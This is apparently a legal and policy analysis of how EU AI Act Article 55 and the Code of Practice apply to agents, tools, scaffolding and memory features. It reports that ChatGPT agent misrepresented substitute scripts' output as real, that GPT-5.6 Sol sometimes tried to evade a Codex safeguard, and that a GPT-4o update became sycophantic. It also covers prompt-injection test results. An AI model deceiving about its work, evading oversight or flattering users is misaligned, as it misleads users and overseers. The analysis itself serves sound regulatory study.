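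Measure 10.1 calls for a detailed description of how the model fits into AI systems, including how the software components feed into each other. The signatory must keep this description up to date and give it to the AI Office on request. It only has to describe what it knows, which should be nearly everything when the product is its own. But the measure only covers description, and a signatory could fully describe a component without ever having tested it.

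These provisions work best when one product contains one model. The Brussels regulation think tank CERRE (2025) points out that many companies now combine several models and services in a single product, which fits poorly with the Act's linear sequence from model to system to deployer. A chatbot might send easy questions to a small model and hard ones to a large one, and use a third as a filter. The Code lets a signatory write one Model Report for several models if the assessment of one makes no sense without the others. It also lists interactions with other AI models as a source of risk. But each assessment still starts from a particular model, so a risk that comes mainly from the combination would be easy to miss.

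### Three readings of the duty

On a model-only reading of Article 55, our company would test the underlying model and leave the browser, the scaffolding and the filters to the rules for AI systems. Supporters of this reading can cite the phrase "of the model" in Article 55(1)(a), the definition of systemic risk, and the European Commission's description of the duty as one to assess and mitigate systemic risks "stemming from those models". They can also argue that equal treatment requires two companies with identical models to have identical duties, even if only one has built a popular app. And since product teams may change their scaffolding every week, an assessment that depended on it might never be finished.

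The best argument against the model-only reading is recital 110 of the Act. According to the European Commission's *Recital 110* page, a model's level of autonomy, "its access to tools" and the provider's release strategy all influence systemic risk. Another concern in the recital is the effects of tool use, including the capacity to control physical systems. A provider that ignored these influences could not properly assess the risk. Even testing tool use in general, without looking at any particular product, goes beyond the bare model. Defenders of the model-only reading might propose such testing, but they would still need to explain why a provider should use generic tools when it knows which ones its customers will have.

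Samuel Carey, a legal scholar at Stockholm University, comes closest to describing the Act in model-only terms, though as a critic. He sees a regulatory "blind spot" because the Act defines systemic risk for models but leaves it uncertain for systems. Systems built on the most advanced models are mostly subject only to transparency duties unless they count as high-risk. Carey considers the distinction between models and systems artificial because systemic risk depends on how the two interact.

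Carey's article describes the Code as still being drafted, so his criticism does not address the final Appendix 3.2. That appendix fills part of the gap for signatories, especially when the model's provider also builds the product. It fills less of the gap when another firm builds the product, because the provider may not know which tools that firm will add.

On a whole-product reading, the company would have to assess the finished agent. Recital 114 offers some support, since the duties apply whether the model is standalone or "embedded in an AI system or a product". Annex XI of the Act, which lists the technical documentation for models, also requires providers of models with systemic risk to describe the system architecture where applicable, in much the same terms as Measure 10.1. Measure 3.5 requires signatories to monitor their models inside their own AI systems after launch. Another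 argument is practical, since a company that builds both the model and the agent has all the access it needs to assess them together.

These points do not establish the whole-product reading. Recital 114 refers to a model embedded in a product, so it means that a provider keeps its duties when it puts the model into a product, not that it must also assess the rest of the product. If anything, "regardless" suggests that the duties are the same whether or not the model is embedded, which supports the model-only reading. Annex XI is about documentation. Recital (b) of the Code explicitly excludes AI systems from the chapter, and many product faults fall outside the definition of systemic risk.

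In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs and vice-chairs who led the drafting explain that they wrote the chapter assuming that only about 5 to 15 providers would have these duties. They asked the Commission to make clear that the duties apply only to risks specific to the frontier of capabilities. Assessing every serious harm a chatbot could cause would go well beyond those risks.

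Arguments for regulating whole products tend to be about what the law should cover. Carey's criticism of the model-system distinction seems to be one of these. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Kasirzadeh and Edwards, 2025) describes AI and digital platforms merging into hybrid structures and develops a new framework for the risks. If its account of those risks is right, that is a reason to change the Act, but it does not show that Article 55 already covers the whole product.

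The model-in-context reading fits the texts best. It gives effect to "use" and "sources" in Article 55(1)(b) and to the factors in recital 110, while still requiring that the risk come from the model's capabilities. The Code's Safety and Security chapter adopts this reading almost explicitly in recital (b) and turns it into a testing requirement in Appendix 3.2. The Commission and the AI Board accepted the Code as adequate, so they evidently considered this kind of assessment sufficient, but that does not prove that Article 55 requires every part of it.

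The weakness of this reading is its lack of a sharp boundary. "Reasonably foreseeable", "considered", "equivalent" and "appropriate" all require judgement, and a determined regulator could use them to bring almost any feature into the assessment. The risk scenarios provide the most workable limit. A feature belongs in the assessment if it could change the likelihood or severity of harm in a scenario. In our company's cyber scenario, that includes the browser, the ability to run unattended and the filter meant to stop attacks, but not the billing page. A realistic voice could matter a great deal in a manipulation scenario but hardly at all in one about biological weapons.

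The Code fairly clearly bars signatories that plan to sell an agent from testing only the bare model. The argument from the Act alone is somewhat weaker, because it depends on one word in Article 55(1)(b) and on non-binding recitals.

### Providers that did not sign

The European Commission expects Meta and other non-signatories to report the measures they have taken and explain how these meet their obligations under Article 55. It suggests they could do this, for example, with a gap analysis that compares their measures with those in the Code. In such an analysis, a non-signatory that tests its model without scaffolding or tools would have to identify that gap and explain why it did not need them.

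The state-of-the-art standard in Article 55(1)(a) also binds providers that have not signed the Code. If serious evaluators routinely give models scaffolding and tools, a provider can hardly claim that testing an agent without them is state of the art. Non-signatories have more freedom over details that appear only in the Code, such as the five random samples or the guideline of 20 business days. For instance, they might replace some laboratory tests with a long trial involving a small group of customers, if they can show that the trial reveals the same risks.

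The European Commission also warns that providers who don't sign the Code may receive more requests, throughout their models' lifecycle, for information and for access so that it can evaluate the models itself. For signatories, it will focus on whether they follow the Code. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls the chapter "the clearest articulation to date" of how the EU expects frontier developers to test and secure their models, so non-signatories are likely to be judged against it too.

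Signatories still have to find out what phrases such as "equivalent scaffolding" mean in practice. The Signatory Taskforce would be a natural place to work this out. According to the European Commission, the AI Office chairs the Taskforce, which is meant to make signatories apply the Code consistently. The AI Office will review the Code at least every two years and may issue guidance in the meantime. If a review changes the text, the Commission will invite existing signatories to sign the updated Code, so the new wording will not bind them automatically.

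## A provider's own agent: tools and scaffolding

In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which browses websites, runs code and works through long tasks for a user. OpenAI trains the model and builds the software around it, so it is in the same position as our company with the agent. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), OpenAI's safety report for the release, came out about two weeks before the Act's model duties began to apply, so Article 55 did not yet require any of the tests in it. The report still shows in detail how one provider divides its testing between model and product.

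### What OpenAI added to the model

ChatGPT agent runs on a new model in the same family as o3, an earlier OpenAI model. It combines the abilities of two existing products: deep research, which reads many sources and writes a report, and Operator, which controls a browser on a remote computer. OpenAI also added a terminal for running code and "connectors" that let the agent read a user's data, such as files in Google Drive.

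OpenAI also trained the model itself to ignore instructions that attackers hide in web pages, to ask users before it buys something or sends an e-mail, and to refuse certain financial tasks. ChatGPT agent therefore differs from o3 in its training as well as its tools. When it does better or worse than o3 in a test, the cause could be either or both.

Other precautions are ordinary software. In "watch mode", the agent pauses if the user leaves while the agent is logged in to something sensitive, such as a bank account. The terminal can download only images and certain datasets. Automated monitors look for hidden instructions. OpenAI also switched off ChatGPT's memory for the agent at launch so that attackers could not extract it through the agent.

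### What OpenAI tested

OpenAI used different set-ups for different tests. In some it ran the model with almost nothing around it, in others it used a scaffold built for research, and in a few it used the agent much as customers would.

| Test | What surrounded the model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous biology requests from expert testers | No filters | Safe answer in 87.9% of cases |
| Hacking challenges | A Linux computer with hacking tools and a research scaffold, but no web browsing | About the same as o3 |
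| Attempts by web pages to make the agent fetch and leak data | A browser, but not the product's other defences | Resisted 67% |
| Tasks with a high risk of leaking private data | The agent, which staff tested by hand | Passed 8 out of 8 |
| Biology knowledge and planning | The agent in ChatGPT, with a version of the model trained not to refuse | Better than o3 on some tasks that need a lot of searching |

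The 67% is worse than the result for Operator running on o3, which had resisted 75% of these attacks. But OpenAI points out that such figures cover only the model's behaviour, not "our full end-to-end stack". An attack that succeeds against the model can still fail if a monitor detects it or the user refuses to confirm the action, so testing the model alone can overstate a product's risk as well as understate it.

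Most attacks of this kind also fall outside Article 55. If a malicious web page tricks an agent into leaking one user's files, that is a serious fault in the product but not a systemic risk. A page that could take over the agents of a million users at once could pose a systemic risk.

The hacking challenges raise a harder problem. OpenAI used more than 100 public challenges and gave the model twelve attempts at each. It focused on results without browsing because the solutions may be online, and looking one up doesn't show that the model can work it out. This makes sense if the aim is to measure reasoning, but an attack the agent finds online can be as useful to a criminal as one it invents. A signatory of the Code with a browsing agent would have to test for that another way, for instance with challenges whose solutions are unpublished.

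### Why OpenAI treated the agent as High in biology

Under OpenAI's own policy on severe risks, the Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the "High" level in biology if it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent could do this. It rated the agent High as a precaution, because OpenAI's earlier models were already close to the threshold and several small improvements could add up to a large one.

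The evidence included tests of the agent with its tools. Eight people from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, used the agent through ChatGPT. They found that it did about as well as o3 on most tasks but better on those that required finding and combining many sources, an ability they thought would be particularly useful to a malicious actor. Seven other experts each spent three to five hours with the agent and rated it near expert level on biology questions. It did worse when it had to carry out tasks, perhaps because of incomplete answers and technical glitches.

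This evidence does not show that the tools alone took the model over the threshold. AI Lab Watch's *ChatGPT Agent*, an outside analysis of the card, concludes that the agent performs similarly to past models like o3. OpenAI applied the rating to "this launch", although it defines the threshold by what a model can do.

Because of the rating, OpenAI added safeguards that exist only in the product. A fast classifier checks all of the agent's traffic for biology content, including user messages, calls to external tools and final answers. It passes any it finds to a second model, which determines whether the user may see the response. In OpenAI's tests, the classifier caught 96% of biology content, and the second model caught 84% of the concerning content in a deliberately difficult set. OpenAI had to test these filters as well as the agent's underlying model to judge whether the remaining risk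 was acceptable.

### GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI began offering GPT-6 Astra through ChatGPT, its API and two cloud services. It rated Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the level above High. Under OpenAI's framework, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems "without human intervention", or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets given only a general goal.

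Both conditions refer to "a model", but testers need to give a model a computer, tools and a loop to run in before they can properly judge whether it meets them. OpenAI's definition of a dangerous model therefore assumes some scaffolding, though not necessarily the scaffolding that customers get.

At least one of OpenAI's tests of Astra came closer to testing the product. According to *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*, an article by the analyst firm Futurum, OpenAI simulated the model's deployment on more than 54,000 internal tasks in Codex, its coding agent. Astra triggered about half as many high-severity flags for misaligned behaviour as the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. It also never tried to get round Auto-Review, a safeguard in Codex, while Sol's rate of attempts was 5%.

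Auto-Review is a component of Codex, so nobody could run that part of the test on the model alone. The 2025 tests with malicious web pages, by contrast, left out the product's other defences. However, the Codex tasks were internal, and customers may give the agent different work or try harder to misuse it.

Tests are also difficult to set up correctly. On 22 September 2026, OpenAI revised Astra's scores on HealthBench, a benchmark for health conversations, because it had misconfigured the earlier evaluations.

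### Where the model ends

The Act does not define an AI agent. The European Commission explains in its FAQ entry *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* that an agent typically contains at least one general-purpose model. An agent is usually also an AI system, because it tends to have some form of interface. The rules for models and systems can therefore both apply to one agent.

The European Commission adds that a model's autonomy and use of tools can be decisive in whether it designates the model as posing systemic risk. It also lists the parts of the Code that deal with agents, including the paragraph of Appendix 3.2 on equivalent scaffolding. But it calls its thinking on agents "only preliminary", so the answer carries even less weight than the Guidelines.

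The Commission also does not explain which parts of an agent belong to the model. Even if a provider has to test the model with tools, other duties depend on what counts as part of the model. For example, Article 55(1)(d) requires cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure, and the Commission's rules on modification apply to changes in a model, not to every change in a product.

*Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to distinguish models from systems. Its review of academic papers and more than 80 definitions from governments, standards bodies and other organisations found that many did not distinguish the two clearly. The paper takes its criteria from the OECD, whose definition of an AI system closely resembles the Act's. The OECD describes a model as a core component that a system uses to make inferences. A model's parameters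 change while developers build it and usually stay fixed after deployment.

Sun and colleagues count something as part of the model if it is a component of the AI system and consists of trained parameters. They also include the architecture, meaning the exact structure of the calculations that turn an input into an output, because parameters can do nothing without it. They define the system as one or more models, an interface, any additional components and the configuration that connects them.

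Under these criteria, a system prompt belongs to the system because it is text. But a company can often get similar behaviour from a prompt or from training. OpenAI trained ChatGPT agent to ask for confirmation before it completes a financial transaction, and in tests it did so every time. If OpenAI had written that rule into the system prompt instead, the rule would have been outside the model, though the user might not have noticed a difference.

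A search tool and the pages it finds are also part of the system. The model's skill in choosing search terms and judging the results comes from training and is stored in its parameters. Testing that skill requires some kind of search tool, even if the tester is interested only in the model.

Planning can be part of either the system or the model. Sun and colleagues place planning modules, memory stores and tool-use mechanisms in the system. That is right for code that divides a job into steps and calls the model for each one. But a developer can also train a model to plan for itself and then use much simpler code. Planning is then part of the model, although the agent does the same job.

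Output filters are the hardest to classify. A list of banned words has no trained parameters, so it is clearly outside the model. Many filters are trained classifiers, though, and Sun and colleagues treat these inconsistently. They count such filters as part of the model in some cases when applying their criteria, but describe output filters as system-level components when discussing the EU rules.

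Another of their rules treats several trained parts as one model if they work together to produce a single inference that they cannot produce on their own. A small adapter that adjusts a model's parameters meets this test. OpenAI's second biology filter does not, because it is a reasoning model that separately assesses a finished response, so it is better to regard it as a separate model in the same system.

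The definition is clear enough to help lawyers and engineers agree on who supplied what. According to Sun and colleagues, a Shanghai court had to settle that question in 2025, when it convicted the two developers of a chatbot app, AlienChat, of producing obscene material. The court held the system's developers at fault rather than the underlying model's, because system-level components had elicited the obscene output. When one company makes both the model and the system, the fault cannot be assigned to a separate model or system developer.

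The definition would work badly as a limit on risk assessment, because a company could take a function out of the assessment by moving it from the parameters into a prompt or a planning loop. Sun and colleagues do not suggest using it this way. They argue that a provider keeps its model duties whatever else it bundles with the model, and they accept that the provider may need filters and other system components to reduce the model's risks. So even a very narrow definition of the model does not imply that Article 55 covers only the model.

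They also argue that if a technical definition is too narrow for a law's purpose, legislators should openly extend the law instead of stretching the word "model". This is a fair criticism of the Code's glossary, which counts tools when distinguishing versions of a model, but not of Appendix 3.2, which covers only testing.

### What legal scholars make of agents

*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) is firmer than the Commission, describing an agent as an AI system, "not a model". If a company builds an agent on another firm's model, the paper explains, the law regulates the agent and the model as separate objects, and the two companies may have different duties. By the same logic, the agent and the model are still separate objects when one company makes both.

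Nannini and colleagues want providers to make an exhaustive inventory of an agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and the people it affects, which they consider more important than classifying the agent's parts. They mainly have the rules for systems in mind, but the same inventory would help with a model's risk scenarios. An entry such as "can send e-mail from the user's account" is more useful for identifying possible manipulation or fraud than the name of the software component that sends the e-mail.

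In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) focus more on who has the information needed to manage risks. They argue that a model's provider cannot fully anticipate risks that arise only in a particular agent architecture, tool configuration and operating environment. Risk management therefore has to continue after the model leaves its developer.

This argument is strong when other firms build the agent. When a provider builds its own, it knows the architecture and the tools, so most of the argument no longer applies, but it still does not know every environment the agent will work in. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an experiment in which Anthropic had its model Claude run a small office shop. An improved version, with a second AI agent acting as chief executive, did much better at Anthropic's offices. The same system then lost more than $1,000 at the Wall Street Journal's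 headquarters and gave away a PlayStation. The stakes were trivial, but Anthropic could not infer from its own office what would happen in someone else's, even though it knew the software well.

*Ahead of the Curve* (Oueslati and Staes-Polet, 2025), a report from the policy organisation The Future Society, concludes that the technical standards under development "will likely fail to fully address risks from agents" (quoted by Nannini and colleagues). Those standards cover AI systems, mainly high-risk ones, and an agent is not necessarily high-risk. Gardhouse and colleagues, who base part of their analysis on that report, say that draft Commission guidelines from May 2026 treat a general-purpose system as high-risk unless its provider clearly excludes high-risk uses throughout its instructions, contracts and terms. A provider that meets this condition avoids the system rules that would require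 the most testing. The assessment of the model may then be the Act's main safeguard against severe risks from the provider's agent.

### How much the surrounding software changes results

A provider could test the bare model and get roughly the right answer if tools and scaffolding made little difference. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* provides the clearest recent measurement of how much difference they make. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of turn-based puzzle games in which players get no explicit instructions and have to discover the rules and the goal by playing.

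ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, tested Astra with two harnesses (the software that connects the model to the games). The Standard harness is minimal and the same for every company's models. It supplies all the information needed to solve a game, but the model must select what to record in its notes for later use.

The Provider Adapter lets a model use the features its developer designed for managing context. Astra's hidden reasoning carries over from one request to the next, and "compaction" condenses long conversations so the model can build on earlier work. The parameters are the same with both harnesses.

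Astra's best score was 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter, at different reasoning effort settings. With the adapter, it scored 36 points higher at maximum effort (98.6% versus 62.7%) and about 80 points higher at low effort (98.0% versus 17.5%). The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra with the adapter and no reasoning effort beat Astra with the Standard harness and maximum effort by 34 points.

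OpenAI had noticed the effect before, when it enabled the same two features for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that Sol solved all six levels of one game, in which no frontier model on the leaderboard had solved more than the first. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, so ARC Prize's own runs with Astra are better evidence.

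Elicitation in a risk assessment is meant to find out what the model can do when someone uses it well, and a test that discards the model's reasoning after each step will not show that. The adapter may add nothing to the model and only stop the Standard harness from discarding its work. That matters when comparing models from different companies, but it makes little difference to a risk assessment.

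Comparisons between models can also mislead when the models ran in different harnesses. The Next Web admits that its launch coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although Sol's figure came from the Standard harness. A provider that wants to show that a new model is no more capable than one it has already assessed should check that both ran in the same harness.

ARC-AGI-3 measures how well a model solves puzzles, not how dangerous it is. A 36-point jump in score therefore does not mean that a model has become that much better at breaking into networks. ARC Prize acknowledges that the games have fixed mechanics and closed-ended goals and do not represent the complexity of the real world. One game has guards and moving patrols, but they follow fixed rules, while a hospital's security team can change its defences during an attack.

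SecureBio's work on ChatGPT agent is more relevant to systemic risk but much smaller. Its World-Class Biology test is a harmless stand-in for dangerous tasks. SecureBio picked ten questions that depend mainly on searching the scientific literature and that o3 usually got wrong. OpenAI reports that the agent answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5 over ten runs.

If o3 had a 15% chance on each question, it would get four or more of the ten right by luck about one time in twenty. The difference is probably real, but ten questions are too few to show how large it is. SecureBio also chose questions on which searching should help, and the agent used a different model from o3. On a virology test, for which SecureBio used 15 hard questions and 10 control questions, the agent did no better than o3.

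During two further tests, on human pathogens and molecular biology, the agent stopped carrying out long chains of searches, reasoning and code and began answering after a single step of about 15 seconds. Its scores on the selected questions fell below o3's. This was an accident rather than a controlled experiment, and outsiders cannot tell whether the model or the software had changed. Still, the drop suggests that the agent's advantage depended on being able to work for a long time.

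Testing an agent with tools can also reveal deception that a provider would want to know about and that a question-and-answer test would miss. In another task, the agent failed to install a program for designing proteins, so it wrote substitute scripts and misrepresented their output as coming from the real program. SecureBio had seen o3 do the same after similar failures.

OpenAI also ran a cyber test in which the amount of help mattered more than the model. It built an imitation of a small online shop's network and ran 30 trials in each of three conditions. In the first, the model got only a goal and a key to log in to the first machine. In the second it also got a rough plan, and in the third it got part of the code needed for the attack. OpenAI found that o3, o4-mini (another of its models) and ChatGPT agent all failed in the first two conditions but succeeded with high accuracy in the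 third.

Partial attack code helps a model much more than a browser or a planning loop does, so this result doesn't measure the effect of scaffolding alone. It is more relevant to the Code's requirement to match what misuse actors could achieve, because a skilled criminal might supply such code. The failures without the code date from July 2025, and given OpenAI's Critical rating for Astra, they are not reliable evidence of what current models can do.

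In other tests, the surrounding software had little or no effect. OpenAI found that browsing somewhat improved performance on questions about practical laboratory knowledge but did not help models reproduce AI research papers, even though the code for those papers was online. Because the effect varies so much between tasks, a provider has to test the model with the tools that matter for each risk, rather than testing it without tools and adding a fixed allowance for them.

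### Testing every configuration

Providers can reasonably object that they cannot test every configuration they sell. Suppose a provider's agent has four optional tools, five levels of reasoning effort and three system prompts, which makes 2^4 × 5 × 3 = 240 configurations. Testing each one for the Code's four compulsory risks would require 960 assessments, and the product team might change a prompt before the testers finished.

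Testing would also be expensive. ARC Prize ran Astra on a single puzzle benchmark at six levels of effort with two harnesses, and the twelve runs cost about $360,000 in total. Tests that need biologists or long attacks on realistic networks could easily cost more.

Even then, the company would not have found the upper limit of what its model can do. OpenAI describes its own results as a lower bound because longer runs, further training or different scaffolding could bring out more capability.

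The reply is that the company does not need to test all 240 configurations, because it knows which ones it sells and what each adds. For a cyber scenario, it can thoroughly test the configuration that seems most useful to an attacker.

This reply is right in principle, but the strongest configuration is not always obvious. With the Standard harness, Astra scored 17.5% at low reasoning effort and 35.2% with none. With the Provider Adapter, its best score came at the "high" setting, not the maximum. A provider should therefore run a few cheap trials to find its strongest configuration before it spends most of its budget on a full assessment.

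A provider may also use one configuration as a stand-in for another. OpenAI, for example, did not rerun its GPT-5 safety tests on the "pro" version, which uses extra computing power in parallel, because it considered the standard version's results strong proxies. That may well have been correct, but it depends on how much the extra computing power helps, and twenty parallel attempts can make an unlikely success probable. A small comparison of the two versions on the hardest tasks would help test this.

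The provider knows less about the files and accounts that users connect to the agent and the websites they send it to. Testing before launch can cover only a sample of these, so the provider has to rely partly on monitoring afterwards. But this doesn't justify leaving the agent's browser out of the tests.

The provider of an agent also decides when its software changes. It can keep one version fixed until testing ends, record exactly which tools and time limits the testers had, and repeat important tests if the agent suddenly behaves differently. SecureBio ran into a fault where the agent began to answer after 15 seconds. Without these precautions, a fault like that could make a model look safer than the one customers will use.

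## Memory and other features added after release

A provider can keep its agent's software fixed during testing, but its product team will want to add features after launch. Many of these features change what customers get without changing the model's parameters. For example, OpenAI has rebuilt ChatGPT's memory repeatedly, both before and after the Act's obligations for general-purpose models began to apply.

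### How ChatGPT's memory has changed

OpenAI began testing memory with a small share of ChatGPT users in February 2024. According to OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024), users could ask ChatGPT to remember something or let it pick up details itself, such as a toddler's love of jellyfish. ChatGPT kept these as short notes that users could read and delete. *Dreaming*, OpenAI's own history of the feature, compares this version to someone who took a few notes and forgot everything else.

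On 10 April 2025 OpenAI extended ChatGPT's memory to all of a user's past conversations. A background process, which OpenAI calls "dreaming", goes through the chat history and selects what to carry into new chats, so users no longer have to ask ChatGPT to remember things. The software developer Willison (2025) thought this made "a huge difference to the way ChatGPT works". Paying users got it first, and free users got a lighter version in June. Neowin's *ChatGPT gets big memory upgrade* reported that the April launch left out the UK and the European Economic Area (EEA), which is the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway.

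In August 2025 OpenAI added project-only memory, which keeps what users say in one project out of their other chats. Willison (2025), in *ChatGPT release notes*, called this the memory feature he had most wanted. In January 2026 ChatGPT became more reliable at finding specific details in old chats, according to Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT’s improved memory makes it feel way more personal*. On 4 June 2026, OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) announced a version that keeps memories up to date, so that a memory of a planned trip to Singapore later becomes one of a past trip. It came first to paying users in the United States, with twice the previous capacity.

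On 20 August OpenAI opened Computer History, a feature that records a user's activity in other apps, to some users in the EEA. The feature requires memory, so some form of memory was evidently available in the EEA by then. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, memory can now also draw on stored files and connected apps such as Gmail, depending on the user's plan and region. ChatGPT may therefore remember things the user never typed into it.

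None of these changes requires new parameters, but OpenAI was also changing its models. It updated GPT-5.5 Instant, then the most-used model in ChatGPT, on 28 May and 24 June 2026, before and after the June memory launch. An outsider who noticed that ChatGPT behaved differently in July could not easily tell which change had caused it.

### When the model itself changes

In April 2025, the month of the big memory extension, OpenAI also released an update to GPT-4o that made the model sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI soon withdrew the update. Unlike memory, the update changed the model itself, although under the Commission's lifecycle rule the updated version would still count as the same model.

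The Act's model duties did not yet apply when OpenAI changed the model. Under the Code, further training that materially changes a model's propensities is a reason to assess it again, and the provider must finish that assessment before releasing the change. This only helps if the provider notices the problem in time. OpenAI changed the model deliberately but did not intend to make it flatter users. A provider whose tests miss such a side effect may have no reason to think its earlier assessment is out of date.

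Some changes are hard to judge from their description. OpenAI wrote that after its June 2026 update, GPT-5.5 Instant should adapt more effectively when users "push back on an answer". That could mean the model corrects its mistakes more readily, or that it gives in to users who are wrong. A provider would need to test the model both when the user is right and when the user is mistaken.

### Monitoring the model inside the product

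Signatories of the Code must monitor a model from its launch until they retire it. If they provide or deploy AI systems that contain their own model, Measure 3.5 requires them to include "monitoring the model as part of these AI systems". Our company must therefore monitor what the model does in its chatbot and its agent, including any features it has added since launch, as well as how developers use the model through its API.

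The purpose is to find out whether a systemic risk may have become unacceptable and whether the Model Report needs an update. Samwald and colleagues list possible methods, such as user feedback, anonymous reporting channels, rewards for people who find faults, and searches of public forums for patterns of use. They also suggest logging inputs and outputs in ways that protect privacy. That protection matters for memory because a log of what the chatbot remembered about someone could reveal more than any single conversation.

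Monitoring can mislead if the company compares the wrong groups. Users who switch memory off may be more cautious than those who leave it on, so a difference between the two groups may not come from memory. A better approach would be to give memory to a random half of users in one country and compare them with the other half for a few weeks. Launching in the United States first also provides early evidence, but American users may differ from European ones in language, politics and how they use the product.

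Measure 3.5 also requires providers to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model, unless it is similarly safe to one already assessed. The evaluators must be able to use the most capable version on the market for the risk they are studying. This may not be enough to test memory, because a new test account has no history and the evaluator sees only how the chatbot behaves on a user's first day. To see how it behaves after six months, the evaluator would need an account filled with realistic invented conversations. The Code does not mention such accounts, and it allows providers to give access through an API, which might leave out the memory feature.

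### When the Model Report needs an update

Under Measure 7.6, a signatory must update its Model Report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" its justification for accepting the model's risks. Samwald and colleagues give five examples of such grounds:

- One of the conditions under which the company had said its justification would fail has come about.
- The model's capabilities, propensities or affordances have changed or will change materially, for instance through further training, additional tools or more computing power at inference time.
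- The model's use, or its integration into AI systems, has changed or will change materially.
- The model or a similar one has been involved in a serious incident or a near miss.
- New developments suggest that the earlier assessment was materially inaccurate, for example because better test methods now exist.

Much depends on how "materially" is read. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI listed 16 changes to its products, including new subscription plans and shareable profiles. Fully assessing each one would be unreasonable, but one of the 16 was "dots", agents that have their own cloud computer and keep working between conversations. On 25 August, OpenAI let its agent ChatGPT Work complete tasks on some websites that require the user to log in. In October, it let GPT-6 Pro run several agents in parallel on one task. Each of these three changes could matter in a cyber scenario even if the model's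 parameters stayed the same.

To update its report under Measure 7.6, the company must repeat the full risk assessment, although it can reuse the parts that are still appropriate, and record what changed and why. It must give the AI Office access to the new report within five business days of approving it internally. The AI Office does not have to approve the feature first.

Even without a particular reason, a signatory must update the report at least every six months if the model is among its most capable models on the market. The signatory can skip this update only if the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances have not changed since the last report, if it will place a more capable model on the market in less than a month, or if the model qualifies as similarly safe or safer for every systemic risk the signatory has identified.

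The first exception does not contain the word "materially" or mention use or integration. On a literal reading, even a minor new tool rules it out, but a large change in how people use the model does not. A provider that adds memory therefore loses this exception if it regards memory as an affordance, but not if it regards memory as part of the surrounding system.

Non-signatories have no fixed six-month deadline, but Article 55 still applies to them after launch. The European Commission expects them to combine continuous measures with more thorough ones "at regular intervals and before key decisions in the lifecycle of the model". Because the Commission counts use as part of a model's lifecycle, the decision to give millions of users a memory feature could be one of these key decisions.

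### Is memory a change to the model?

The deadline for the update depends on what triggers it. If the trigger is a "deliberate change to a model", the company must finish the assessment and the new report before it makes the change available on the market. For other triggers, it must finish within a reasonable time after learning of them. A company that adds memory therefore needs to know whether it has changed the model or only the product.

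The glossary says that versions of a model may differ in their access to tools. It does not mention memory, but it only gives examples, so the omission is weak evidence that memory is excluded. Memory can also work much like a tool. When ChatGPT looks up a detail in a chat from last year, the process is similar to searching a database.

The second example in Measure 7.6 further supports treating memory as a change to the model. It lists additional tools and extra inference compute as ways in which "the model's" affordances change, although neither changes the parameters. If a new search tool can change the model in this sense, access to years of private conversations should be able to as well. The signatories also recognise that they should interpret the Code in light of its purpose, and an assessment is most useful before a risky feature reaches users.

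The Code's definition of a system prompt includes "contextual information provided to a model before a user interaction begins". A summary of the user's life that the software inserts at the start of every chat fits that description well. The Model Report must contain the system prompt. The company could not submit a separate prompt for each user, but it could submit the template and explain how the software fills it in.

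The case against rests mainly on the structure of Measure 7.6, which lists changes in the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances as one kind of trigger and changes in its use and integration as another. The rule on finishing before release refers only to a deliberate change "to a model". If every new product feature counted as such a change, there would have been little reason to list integration separately. Recital 97 and the definition by Sun and colleagues also support treating memory as part of the system.

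Companies also have a practical argument, because a full assessment includes 20 business days of testing and could delay a feature by a month or more. OpenAI changed its memory controls on 12 June, 14 August and 27 August 2026. If each change had counted as a new version of the model, the assessments for the two August changes would have overlapped.

This last argument is weaker than it looks, because a company only has to update the report if the change materially undermines its earlier justification, and a button that deletes memories would not do that. The argument from the structure of Measure 7.6 is better, but it applies more naturally to a feature that only makes the model available in a new place, such as a spreadsheet add-in, than to one that gives the model new information about each user. On balance, a major extension of memory like the one in April 2025 should count as a change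 to the model, though a signatory could reasonably disagree.

The two views differ less in practice for a provider's own product than for another firm's. Measure 7.6 applies to material changes that "will" happen as well as those that have happened. Our company knows about its own memory feature months before launch, so even if memory counts only as integration, the reasonable time for an update starts well before any customer can use the feature. A company can remove the doubt by naming long-term memory in its first Model Report as a condition under which its justification would no longer hold.

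Memory could change the parameters in another way, through later training. OpenAI may use chats and memories from personal accounts to improve its models, unless the user turns this off. If our company also trained its model on what the chatbot had remembered, it would clearly be changing the model.

### What memory could do to users

OpenAI's published figures on memory measure usefulness. Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* reports that, by the company's own scores, factual recall rose from 67.9% in 2025 to 82.8% in 2026, adherence to users' preferences from 55.3% to 71.3%, and long-term accuracy from 52.2% to 75.1%.

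None of the three scores measures whether memory makes ChatGPT more sycophantic, more persuasive or harder to give up. A better score on preferences could even be a warning sign, because remembering that a user is vegetarian and suggesting suitable recipes takes much the same ability as remembering that a user likes praise and praising them.

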